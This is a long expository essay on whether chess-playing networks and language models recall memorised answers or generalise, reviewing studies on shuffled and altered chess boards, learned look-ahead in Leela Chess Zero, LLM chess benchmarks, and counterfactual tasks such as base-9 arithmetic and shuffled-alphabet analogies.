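Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested that possibility in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They took Ruoss and colleagues' roughly 528 million positions, removed two classes of board, and trained a 270-million-parameter network on the rest by behavioural cloning. In one class, a player had more pieces of some type than normal, such as three white queens. In the other, a player had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both arise only when a pawn promotes, and together they made up 0.43% of the data.

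The researchers tested the network on these boards and on shuffled starting positions, some of which broke even the rules of Chess960. They also built boards that no sensible game would produce, with two kings, two to four white rooks and between three and fifteen white knights. The network could propose illegal moves. The researchers judged its moves by whether they were Stockfish's first choice or among its top ten.

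| Test boards | Legal moves (%) | Engine's first choice (%) | In engine's top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100 | 70.5 | 96.9 |
| Familiar game positions | 100 | 56.3 | 94.2 |
| Puzzles with removed kinds of board | 99.6 | 67.7 | 92.9 |
| Game positions with too many of a piece | 97.2 | 30.5 | 43.1 |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6 | 30.6 | 50.5 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 | 88.8 |
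| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0 | 22.8 | 84.6 |
| Crowds of knights and rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 | 13.8 |

The network's knowledge of how the pieces move carried over to new kinds of positions. It made only four illegal moves in the 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles, each time trying to move a pinned piece in a way that would have exposed its own king to check. Of those positions, 342 contained a pinned piece, so it usually followed this rule too.

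The quality of its moves is harder to interpret. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, the drop from 70.5% to 67.7% on puzzles could be chance. But a puzzle usually has only one good move, which an extra queen in the corner may not affect. In ordinary game positions, the network's agreement with Stockfish's first choice fell from 56.3% to about 30% on the kinds of board removed from its training. Some of this drop may come from the scoring, because a player with three queens often has many winning moves, and the score doesn't show how many of the network's other choices would also have won.

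The top-ten figures for shuffled starting positions are less impressive than they look, because White has at most 20 legal first moves and a random legal move would be in the top ten at least half the time. In 695 of the 959 Chess960 positions, the network advanced its c-pawn or d-pawn two squares, while Stockfish did so in only 267. These are standard opening moves in ordinary chess, and people new to Chess960 also stick to the first moves they know.

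On the boards crowded with knights, the network still made legal moves most of the time, but it picked Stockfish's first choice, or one of its top ten, only about as often as a random legal move would. This comparison uses a rough count of 60 or 70 legal moves per board on average.

### Whole games of Chess960 and Horde

Mészáros and colleagues also entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It scored 61% in standard chess and finished third of the six players. In Chess960 it scored 36% and came fifth. Against equally strong opponents, that drop would correspond to roughly 180 Elo points. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so weaker opening play can't explain the whole drop. The network's judgement must also have been worse in the positions that followed.

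On Lichess, the network seemed to do as well in Chess960, where its rating was 1571, as in fast standard games, where it was 1550. The researchers suggest that human opponents also rely on memorised openings and patterns, so shuffling the pieces hurts both sides. That is plausible, but the comparison is weak because each rating rests on 100 games and the mix of opponents differed greatly. Humans were the opponents in 14% of the standard games and 57% of the Chess960 games. The tournaments are better evidence because the network faced the same engines in both kinds of chess.

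A smaller network in Ruoss and colleagues' study, with nine million parameters, did much worse on Lichess at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-rank pieces. It was rated 2054 in standard chess and 1539 in Chess960. Lichess rates the two games separately, so the 515-point gap is only a rough guide to how much weaker the network was at Chess960.

Horde differs more from standard chess. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network made legal moves 96% of the time but finished last in a tournament against five levels of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine that supports chess variants. It won 76 of 500 games, 31 as White and 45 as Black. The paper's text reports 76 wins as Black, but its results table shows that 76 is the total. Mészáros and colleagues say that the network learns as Black that capturing is good. Since it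 had no training in Horde, it more likely learned this from standard chess, where taking undefended pieces is usually right.

The paper's 2026 conference version, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, describes the network's grasp of the rules as robust and its strategic reasoning as "more limited". I think this description fits the results better than the original title does.

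### Did KinGPT only match patterns?

Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained KinGPT, a much smaller network with 25 million parameters, on positions paired with their best moves. Tang tested three versions on 300 mate-in-one, mate-in-two and mate-in-three puzzles, which together contained 600 positions to solve.

The version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions found the right move 81.7% of the time, and 98.5% of its moves were legal. Another version, trained on 54,681 positions from games that Stockfish played against weaker versions of itself, found the right move only 2.2% of the time, and 28.3% of its moves were legal. A version trained on both sets found the right move 84.6% of the time, which is within the margin of error of the puzzle-trained version's score.

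KinGPT outscored some much larger language models that other researchers had trained on chess. Tang argues that such models' puzzle scores are "largely explained by pattern-matching" and do not show a deeper understanding of the game, since KinGPT can only solve puzzles.

The experiment is evidence against pattern-matching, if that means retrieving a stored answer. Tang removed the test positions from the puzzle training set, so the network had no stored answers to retrieve. However, the filter caught only exact matches and could have left near-copies, such as a position with one irrelevant pawn on a different square.

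Pattern-matching could also mean recognising a familiar mating arrangement and playing the move that goes with it. This is quite likely part of what KinGPT does. In a wider test, the version trained on both sets found the first move in 91% of back-rank mates, which tend to look alike, but in only 48% of puzzles about trapping a piece. This kind of pattern-matching, which chess masters also use, is a way of generalising to new positions. A high score doesn't show whether the network also calculates.

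The game-trained version's failure is weak evidence that skill at finding good moves in games doesn't carry over to puzzles, because the network played mostly illegal moves and so hadn't learned the rules. Its training set was about 244 times smaller than the puzzle set, as well as different in kind. I estimate that training went over each position several thousand times, which encourages a network to memorise the examples. Ruoss and colleagues found that networks with seven million parameters or more began to overfit, fitting their training examples at the expense of new ones, when they learned from only 10,000 games. Tang's version had 25 million parameters and learned from 1,050 games.

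Networks do learn to solve puzzles if they are trained on enough game positions. When Ruoss and colleagues trained a nine-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's moves in a million games, it solved 65.7% of their test puzzles from start to finish. Tang says only that the result raises the possibility that puzzle skill "does not emerge cheaply" from game data.

A better reason to doubt that KinGPT's score measures general chess understanding is that every puzzle has a winning or saving move to find, whereas most positions in a game don't. Finding out how narrow the puzzle-trained version is would require testing it on quiet positions where the best move only improves a piece.

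### Chess concepts on shuffled boards

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, searched Ruoss and colleagues' 270-million-parameter network for six ideas that people use, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (secure squares deep in the opponent's half). They trained simple classifiers called probes on standard positions to tell from the network's internal activity whether a position illustrated a given idea. They then tested the probes on 240 Chess960 positions that strong players had labelled.

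One type of probe recognised knight outposts 83.6% of the time in standard positions and 72.4% in Chess960. Lomasov and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by 10 to 20% overall in Chess960, and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and lacks abstract understanding. The drops in their table are smaller, ranging from about 1.5 to 12 percentage points and averaging 7.6.

Even that drop may not be due to the network. The probes had learned only from standard positions, so they could have picked up details that happen to accompany an outpost in ordinary chess. They could then do worse on Chess960 even if the network represented outposts equally well on both kinds of board. The Chess960 positions may also be harder to classify, as the researchers suggest. Probes trained and tested on Chess960 alone often did even worse, but with only 40 positions per idea, they had little to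 learn from.

The study gives some evidence that the network's internal activity depends on the type of position, but it doesn't show that memorised openings cause the difference or that the network uses these ideas to choose its moves.

### Looking ahead without a search program

A network that chooses a move in one pass could still work out some of the move's consequences during that pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a network with search. They studied the network without the search. It has 109 million parameters and had learned to predict which moves a search would favour.

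In one example, White puts a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook mates on h4. The researchers made a small change to the board at h6 and ran the network on the changed position. They then copied the resulting internal activity, one square at a time, into the network's calculation for the original board. In the early layers, the copied activity mattered most at h6. In the middle layers it mattered at h4, where the rook would land two plies after the knight moved, and in the late layers at g6, where the knight was about to move.

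The pattern held on average across 22,500 puzzles. In one middle layer, disturbing the square where the player's second move would land cut the probability of the right first move from, for example, 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the square where the first move landed, disturbing any other square usually had much less effect. A probe could also identify the second move's landing square from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random parameters.

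Another of Jenner and colleagues' experiments suggests that the network works out what a piece would do from its new square, rather than storing the whole combination, including its last move, as a single pattern. Some parts of the network link squares that are a rook's move apart, and others link squares a knight's or bishop's move apart. If the later move was a rook move, for example, the researchers blocked the rook links leading out of the square where the rook landed. Blocking the links for the right type of piece greatly reduced the network's preference for the correct first move in 60% of the puzzles they used for this test, while blocking the links for other pieces had little effect.

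Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, so their results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found weak traces of moves up to the seventh ply. In puzzles with two promising lines, disturbing the squares used in one often made the network switch to the other, which suggests that it considers more than one line. How far ahead it looked varied greatly with the type of position.

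The network can find the right move by looking ahead and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that the same Leela network would have played after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not at the end, even though the signs of look-ahead were still there. Most of these puzzles called for a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Human experts can also miss a better move because of a familiar one, but here the network had already found the better move. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that a network failed to work out the right one. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal activity to weaken its preference for safe play, it played the right move in 71.7% of these puzzles.

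## Why do language models play known openings better than strange positions?

Networks trained only on chess mostly make legal moves, even on boards unlike any in their training. General language models, for which chess is only a small part of the training text, do much worse. In tests by Pleiss and colleagues, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost an average of 11.7 centipawns per move in well-known opening positions and 298.8, roughly the value of a knight or bishop, on boards with randomly scattered pieces.

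The researchers conclude that memorisation is these models' main strength and that their generalisation "seems brittle". They use "memorisation" to mean accuracy on familiar material, whatever produces it. But openings and scattered boards differ in more than familiarity.

### Five hundred positions of each kind

The study used 500 well-known opening positions, 500 new positions reached by random legal moves, and 500 boards with scattered pieces. A model received each position as a line of text listing the pieces row by row, and had to give the strongest move with a reason of at most three sentences. Stockfish calculated how many centipawns the move lost, up to 1,000. An illegal move also counted as a loss of 1,000, because the researchers treated it like losing by checkmate.

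The tests covered three generations of GPT in September and October 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. The models that could reason before answering used their lowest reasoning setting, except in one set of runs with GPT-5. The table gives the average loss in centipawns, with the share of illegal moves in brackets.

| Model and setting | Known openings | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
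|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 (3.0%) | 441 (21.0%) | 838 (65.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest setting | 35 (2.2%) | 434 (17.0%) | 830 (72.0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest setting | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8.2%) | 729 (51.6%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12.4%) |

(The GPT-5 rows come from a second scoring of the same answers, which used another notation for the moves and gave slightly different losses.)

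At the lowest settings, every model proposed illegal moves on more than half of the scattered boards. The older GPT-3.5 did so on 96% of them. In one of these positions, White is in check and has a pawn one step from promotion. Stockfish moves the king to safety, after which Black can't stop the pawn. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 proposed an illegal capture elsewhere that left White in check. With moderate reasoning, it answered the check with a legal capture, but White was no longer winning afterwards.

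### Does accuracy on familiar material mean recall?

This study's definition of memorisation would cover most practised human skill. A club player who has spent twenty years on rook endings plays them better than other endings, and by this definition the difference is memorisation, even if the player calculates every move. Leela Chess Zero, the engine used for comparison, lost only 3.9 centipawns a move in the known openings. By the same definition, it would be the best memoriser in the study, although it learned only from games against itself and searched for up to two seconds before each move.

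GPT-5's results in the openings are also hard to explain by recall alone. Counting only legal moves, its average loss fell from 26 centipawns with minimal reasoning to 9 with moderate reasoning, when it wrote about 3,400 tokens per position. If the model were only retrieving book moves, the extra reasoning should have helped little. This evidence isn't conclusive, because reasoning can also help a model recall stored facts.

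Language models were certainly trained on these opening positions, and they may well be reproducing many of the moves from memory. We can't tell how many from the scores alone, but the opening results are still not evidence against memorisation.

### Are the strange positions simply harder?

Leela's loss rose from 3.9 centipawns in the openings to 53.7 on the scattered boards, so the scattered boards were harder even for a very strong engine. In a known opening, almost all the pieces are still on the board, many moves are playable, and a random legal move worsens the position by only about one pawn. On a scattered board, a queen may be under attack from the start, and a single mistake can lose the game.

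Pleiss and colleagues measure the generalisation gap by dividing the loss on scattered boards by the loss in known openings. This ratio was about 14 for Leela, 16 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 25 for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. Taken literally, these figures mean that Leela generalises only a little better than GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and that GPT-5 generalises worse with more reasoning, even though more reasoning improved its play in all three groups. This is partly because a very small loss in the openings makes the ratio large, while the 1,000-centipawn limit on loss lowers it for a model that makes many illegal moves.

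Leela isn't a reliable measure of difficulty either. Its network learned from games that began in the normal starting position, so scattered boards are unfamiliar to it too. Comparing a model's legal moves with random legal moves in the same kind of position accounts for difficulty better. At the lowest reasoning settings, GPT-5 beat random play by a factor of about four in the openings, but no GPT model beat it on the scattered boards. The quality of play therefore does collapse on scattered boards when models answer with little or no reasoning.

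The positions reached by random moves are the most useful comparison. They have nearly as much material as the openings and an average of about 31 legal moves, compared with 26 in the openings. Yet GPT-5's rate of illegal moves at minimal reasoning was seven times as high as in the openings, and Claude's was nearly eight times as high. Something about unfamiliar arrangements made these models track the board less accurately, even when the arrangements were not extreme.

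### The rules that never change

Pleiss and colleagues accept that harder positions could explain part of the drop in move quality. They had no human players for comparison, and people might also choose weaker moves on scattered boards. They think this objection is much weaker against their results on illegal moves, because the rules are the same in every position and checking a move against them takes a limited number of steps and no judgement. Someone who knows the rules should therefore become slower on a strange board without breaking them more often.

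As evidence about people, they cite a 2023 experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan. Experts and novices had to detect double checks, with the pieces shown as either the usual symbols or letters. Players were slower with letters, but both groups made errors less than 1% of the time with either notation. The comparison with the language models is loose, because the players did a much simpler task and could look at a board. A closer test would be to read a scattered position aloud to players and ask them for a move at once, which even good players would probably find hard.

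Illegal moves are easier to make in some positions than in others, even though the rules are the same. The player to move was in check in 54% of the scattered boards, compared with 0.4% of the openings and 3.4% of the positions after random moves. A player in check may have only two or three legal moves, so most natural-looking moves are illegal. Depending on the model, positions in check accounted for 57% to 97% of all illegal moves on scattered boards. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 played an illegal move in 21.9% of the scattered positions where it was in check and in only 0.9% of the others (about two out of 230).

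Check doesn't explain all of the increase in illegal moves. In positions without check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rose from 33% after random moves to 52% on scattered boards, and the other models' rates rose too. A competent player with time to think would very rarely miss checks as often as one position in five. The argument from legality therefore works well against models answering quickly. Against GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, it rests mostly on the model's failure to notice or answer a check.

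The token limit and the scoring rule may have exaggerated the problem. Claude was limited to 1,024 tokens per answer, and 200 of its 500 answers on scattered boards reached that limit after it started by reasoning in prose, against its instructions. The researchers counted an answer as illegal if it was cut off before giving a legal move. Without the cut-off answers, Claude's illegal rate was 54.3% instead of 72%.

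The other possible explanation is how the board was described to the models. The text of a common opening position may split into familiar tokens, while that of a strange position breaks into unusual fragments, so some mistakes could come from misreading the board. Pleiss and colleagues did not test other ways of describing the positions. They regard this dependence on familiar text as part of the same failure to generalise, but someone who misreads an unfamiliar notation may still know the rules of chess.

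Leela made no illegal moves at all, but this is not evidence about its network, because the engine's program considers only legal moves.

### What reasoning adds

Moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by 77% in the openings, 85% in the positions after random moves, which were new but looked fairly normal, and 65% on the scattered boards. It also eliminated illegal moves in the first two groups.

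Pleiss and colleagues nonetheless conclude that written-out reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, based on the gain per token. GPT-5 wrote about 3,400 tokens for an opening position, 11,800 after random moves and 17,000 for a scattered board. The percentage improvement per thousand tokens was 22.5% in the openings, 7.2% after random moves and 3.8% on the scattered boards.

This calculation can't support the conclusion. An improvement can never exceed 100%, so whenever a model thinks longer about harder positions, the gain per token will look small. By the same reasoning, a grandmaster who spends one minute on an easy move and thirty on a difficult one would be relying on recall. The figures show that thinking about strange positions takes many tokens and often fails, but not that the thinking consists of recall.

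The claim that progress is slowing has a similar weakness, because it relies on results from GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, which leaves out the reasoning that helped it most. In that comparison, the loss on scattered boards fell by less than 6% from GPT-4o to GPT-5, after falling by about 9% in the generation before.

### When the usual best move is a blunder

Changing a rule while keeping the board normal avoids some of these difficulties. In atomic chess, a capture causes an explosion that removes the capturing piece, the captured piece and every piece on the neighbouring squares except pawns. Taking an undefended rook with the queen wins a rook in ordinary chess, but in atomic chess it also loses the queen. A player can win by blowing up the enemy king.

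In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti collected 200 positions in which the best move in standard chess is a severe blunder under atomic rules. Half came from standard games and half from atomic ones. They gave each position to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 under both sets of rules and measured how much the models' moves reduced the chance of winning. The average reduction was 2.1 to 4.6 times larger under atomic rules. More reasoning narrowed the gap but did not close it.

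The researchers call this policy-level memorisation, meaning that a model has stored a habit of choosing certain moves and keeps following it when it no longer fits. Some of the models' written reasoning supports this explanation. In a pattern the researchers call unpropagated refutation, a model correctly works out that a move fails under the atomic rule, then plays it anyway. A companion paper, *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, reports that this happened even though the prompt contained the full text of the rule.

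However, the models must have been relying considerably on the stated rule, and not simply playing ordinary chess, because their performance collapsed when Co and Konuganti removed the rule from the prompt. The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers chose the positions. *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization* describes the selection as a way to measure worst-case performance, and without it the effect was hidden. The ratios therefore show how badly habits from ordinary chess can mislead a model rather than how well it plays atomic chess in general.

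People have such habits too. Experienced players carry their usual first moves into Chess960, and a familiar combination can keep an expert from seeing a better one. A strong player who had learned the atomic rule five minutes earlier would very likely make some of the same mistakes. Playing a move just after refuting it seems stranger and is harder to explain by the difficulty of the new rule.

### Turning and mirroring the board

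Rotating the board by 90 degrees doesn't change the value of a position without pawns or castling, because the other pieces move the same way in every direction. Mirroring the board left to right doesn't change the value either, even with pawns, as long as the castling rights also switch sides. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) used these facts in *Beyond Accuracy* to test whether language models judge positions by the relations between the pieces or by the squares those pieces usually stand on. They asked six models to evaluate positions in centipawns, using about 3,000 positions across all their tests.

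GPT-5.1's average error was about 362 centipawns on standard positions and more than 2,500 on rotated ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Turbo evaluated positions consistently under all the changes, so not all language models have this weakness.

GPT-5.1's error on standard positions was 362 centipawns, or more than three and a half pawns. The study calls this near-optimal, but it means the model's accuracy was already poor before anyone turned the board. A model that evaluated every position as equal would pass the consistency test perfectly without understanding chess. The exact figures deserve some caution too, because in the paper's worked example Stockfish gives White an advantage of only 2.5 pawns with a king and rook against a lone king, which is a forced win.

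Human masters would also do worse on a rotated board, since they remember mirrored positions less well than normal ones. A player can depend on familiar squares and still play chess very well, so a model's failure on this test shows that its knowledge is tied to particular squares, but not that it knows nothing else about chess.

### Where the newest models stand

Scores from 2025 are a poor guide to current models. When Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) appeared on 10 December 2025, every leading model solved fewer than 40% of its 100 positions. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reports that by 11 July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 64%, the highest score among 55 models. Epoch released a revised version of the test in October 2026, and scores on the two versions are not exactly comparable.

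Epoch generated the positions itself and had not published them anywhere else. Each side began with six random moves, then versions of Stockfish of varying strength continued the game. A program selected positions where the player had missed the single best move, and discarded those where that move was an obvious capture. Exact recall can't explain success on these puzzles, although familiar patterns can still help. The positions most resemble the ones Pleiss and colleagues reached by random moves, and the rise to 64% in seven months is evidence against the idea that progress on unfamiliar positions has nearly stopped. The same may not be true of boards with scattered pieces.

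Epoch also tested five people on 20 puzzles each. Two players, rated 2400 and 2035, both scored 75%, and the other three people scored between 40% and 50%. Their puzzles were slightly harder than the full set, and models scored an average of 5.4 percentage points lower on them. Even allowing for that, GPT-5.6 Sol probably did better than three of the five people, though the comparison is rough because each person had only 20 puzzles.

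Models score higher on public puzzles than on Epoch's. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) reports that GPT-5 solved 100% of back-rank mates, 88% of forks and 68% of puzzles that called for a defensive move. Epoch's puzzles are difficult even for strong players, so leaked answers may not fully explain the difference. Reasoning also seems to matter a great deal, since the chat version of GPT-5 solved only 68% of the same back-rank mates and 48% of the forks.

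Whole games are harder still, because one illegal move or blunder can undo thirty good ones. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) had more than 50 models play full games against an opponent that moved at random. The models could ask for a list of legal moves, but many still could not beat this opponent consistently. Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that GPT-5.5 led the same project's leaderboard in late May 2026 with an Elo rating of 1532, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on 1511. Doroshenko also reported that a different leaderboard had rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1869 a month earlier. Because the same model's ratings differed by more than 350 points, these ratings can't be compared across leaderboards, let alone with those of human tournament players.

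A high rating may also come from only one part of a system. In October 2026, Adithya Bhaskar, Jeffrey Cheng and Danqi Chen of Princeton released Queen, a language model that plays at a rating of 2697 and explains its moves. Inside it, a network taken from Leela Chess Zero processes the board and passes the result to a small language model. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that the network alone is rated 2987. Without the network, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

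## How can one tell whether an answer was recalled or worked out?

An adult and a language model will both say 15 when asked for 7 + 8. Either could have remembered the answer or calculated it, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. Recalling an answer here means retrieving one stored for that particular problem, and working it out means using a method that would also give the right answer to other problems.

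Researchers mainly either change the problem so that a stored answer becomes wrong, or study how the answer is produced, by timing a person or examining the activity inside a network. Atomic chess is an example of the first method, but chess positions vary so much in difficulty that simpler tasks often give clearer results.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave four language models 11 familiar tasks, then the same tasks with one background assumption changed. For arithmetic, they changed the number base. The sum 45 + 36 is 81 in base 10 but 82 in base 9, where columns carry at nine instead of ten, so 5 + 6 leaves 2 and carries 1. Someone who knows how to add can adapt by carrying earlier, but a memorised list of base-10 sums would give the wrong answer here.

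The researchers describe a task as a function *f*<sub>*w*</sub>(*x*), where *x* is the question and *w* is the set of assumptions behind it. Most tests of generalisation use a new *x* and keep *w* the same. Changing *w* makes a question that has leaked into the training data of little use to the model, because its answer is now different.

A model could also fail because it missed the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues added an easy question that depends on the rule, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (it is 20). In the chess task, they swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops and asked whether a short opening was legal. White cannot begin with knight to f3 after the swap, because the kingside knight starts on f1 instead of g1. The easy question was where the knights and bishops started.

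The table gives GPT-4's accuracy when the prompt told it to think step by step.

| Task and change | Usual rule (%) | Changed rule (%) | Easy question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Working out what a program does, with lists numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Logic, with premises that contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
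| Legality of chess openings, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Placing objects on a map, with north and south swapped | 98.0 | 71.0 | 100 |
| The card game SET, with one matching rule reversed | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

Guessing would give 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4's score shows almost no ability to judge openings with the pieces swapped, although it could correctly identify their positions. The models still beat chance on most tasks. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general skill but often relied on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

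Models seem to do better under conditions they have practised. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74% in base 16, which programmers use, but 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10.

Two further results make it less likely that GPT-4 was reciting sums. First, sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%. Sixteen examples can't supply the answers to all the other sums, so the model must have been applying some method, though Wu and colleagues stress the remaining gap with base 10. Second, it added four-digit numbers correctly 83.4% of the time in base 10, against 14.6% in base 9. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and most of those sums have probably never appeared in any text. The researchers take the slow decline in base 10 accuracy as numbers get longer to be a sign of memorisation, but a well-practised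 method that works mainly in base 10 is a better explanation than a store of answers.

### How newer models do

The models in that study date from early 2023, before developers trained models specifically to reason. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, on common and rare versions of the same tasks. One task was decoding shift ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers (*Embers of Autoregression*, 2023). A shift of 12 is no harder but much rarer.

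Earlier models did far better on the common versions of the tasks. The gap nearly disappeared with o1, which formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. The gap returned on harder tasks. When all the words in a list began with *i*, for example, o1 sorted them more reliably into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also used far more tokens on the rare acronyms and ciphers, even where its accuracy was the same, so a test that records only right and wrong answers would miss this difference.

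o1's accuracy on the ciphers also depended on the wording of the answer, ranging from 92% when the hidden message was a likely piece of English to 47% when it was very unlikely. The model was evidently doing some decoding, since it could recover improbable messages, but its expectations about ordinary text helped it with likely messages and misled it on unlikely ones.

Small models can still depend heavily on familiar facts. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models that had been trained by trial and error to reason. They scored 74.8% and 64.2% on ordinary problems, but 41.2% and 36% when the premises contradicted known facts. The paper concludes that models "consistently default to reciting memorized knowledge", which is too strong, because both models answered more than a third of the altered questions correctly.

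### When a lower score is evidence of recall

A lower score on an altered task is evidence of recall only if the task has not become harder in some other way. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not always guarantee this. In one of their tasks, the model had to give a particular note of a well-known tune in an unusual key. Musicians often recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, which adds a step. A model that did the same would make more mistakes in the unusual key, even though its grasp of music was the same.

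Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, discuss such cases using a distinction from linguistics between performance, which is how well a system does on a given test, and competence, which is what it can do under fair conditions. A student may fail an exam through nerves despite knowing the subject, or pass by cheating without knowing it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily accept that a language model can succeed without competence, but tend to forget that it can fail despite having it.

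One reason for such failures is a side demand, something the test requires besides the skill in question. To find out whether a model knows English grammar, a researcher might ask it which is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". The model then has to understand a question about grammar as well as know the grammar. Comparing the probabilities it gives the two sentences avoids the side demand and often shows more knowledge.

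A model may also fail because it has too little computation. A person may fail to multiply two large numbers mentally but succeed with pen and paper, and language models often need to write out intermediate steps for the same reason. If a model fails when it must answer at once but succeeds when it can write more, the first failure is little evidence that it lacks a method.

Finally, a model may have a sound method whose output some other process overrides. Millière and Rathkopf expect the objection that a competence so easily overridden is simply fragile. They reply that the model has the method if researchers can isolate it inside the network, even when other processes interfere with it. That is a reasonable answer to whether the model has learned the method, but it doesn't reassure people who have to rely on the model's answers.

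Defenders might excuse every failure in this way, but their excuses can be tested. If counting is supposed to be the obstacle, researchers can help the model count and see whether its score recovers.

The kind of mistake is often more informative than the number of mistakes. A model that answers 83 to the base-9 sum above has probably made a slip in calculation, while one that answers 81 has given the base-10 answer. Wu and colleagues found something similar in their logic task, where models were more often right when the correct verdict on a conclusion agreed with what they had learned about the real world.

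Even the answer 81 doesn't prove recall, because the model could have calculated it in base 10. Altered tasks can show that a skill depends on familiar conditions, but they can't always distinguish a stored answer from a method that works only under those conditions. A high score is easier to interpret, because recalling old answers can't explain it if the altered version is unfamiliar and those answers no longer apply.

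### The dispute over a shuffled alphabet

A long argument about an altered task began in 2023, when the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed students on several kinds of analogy. In one kind, *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, and the question is what *i j k l* becomes. Most people say *i j k m*.

Damian Hodel and Jevin West suspected that GPT-3 was drawing on similar puzzles in its training data. In *Response* (2023), they told the model to use a shuffled alphabet that included the sequence *k w b f z t* and, later, *q a h v g m*.

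Suppose the alphabet is reordered so that *m* comes two places after *v*. If *q a h v* becomes *q a h m*, the last letter has moved forward two places, and the same rule turns *k w b f* into *k w b t*. GPT-3 and GPT-4 both did worse on puzzles of this sort than on puzzles that used the normal alphabet.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave people and language models analogy puzzles, and varied the alphabet by shuffling between two and twenty letters or replacing the letters with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell sharply. Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75.4% and GPT-4 solved 45.2%. They conclude that the models lacked the robustness of human analogy-making.

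Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* and attributed the failures to counting. To use an unfamiliar alphabet, a model has to work out each letter's position in the list, and language models of the time were bad at counting. The researchers gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. Without being told to, it usually wrote code to look up the positions. It then solved 40 of 60 puzzles with steps of one place and 30 of 60 with steps of two, matching the people they tested.

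GPT-4's mistakes also somewhat resembled people's. In a puzzle where the intended rule is to sort the letters, someone might instead swap the second and fourth letters, which fits the example equally well. Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 (46%) followed a valid alternative rule like this, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

Millière and Rathkopf use the dispute to illustrate side demands. They argue that counting along a list is trivial for a person who has the list in view but hard for a model that can't count reliably, so the same puzzle tests different things in people and models.

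Difficulty with counting may not explain all of the models' errors. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next or previous letter in an altered alphabet, and many of the puzzles need little more counting than that. In the example that Webb and colleagues print, GPT-4 used its program to apply the rule as well as to find the letters' positions.

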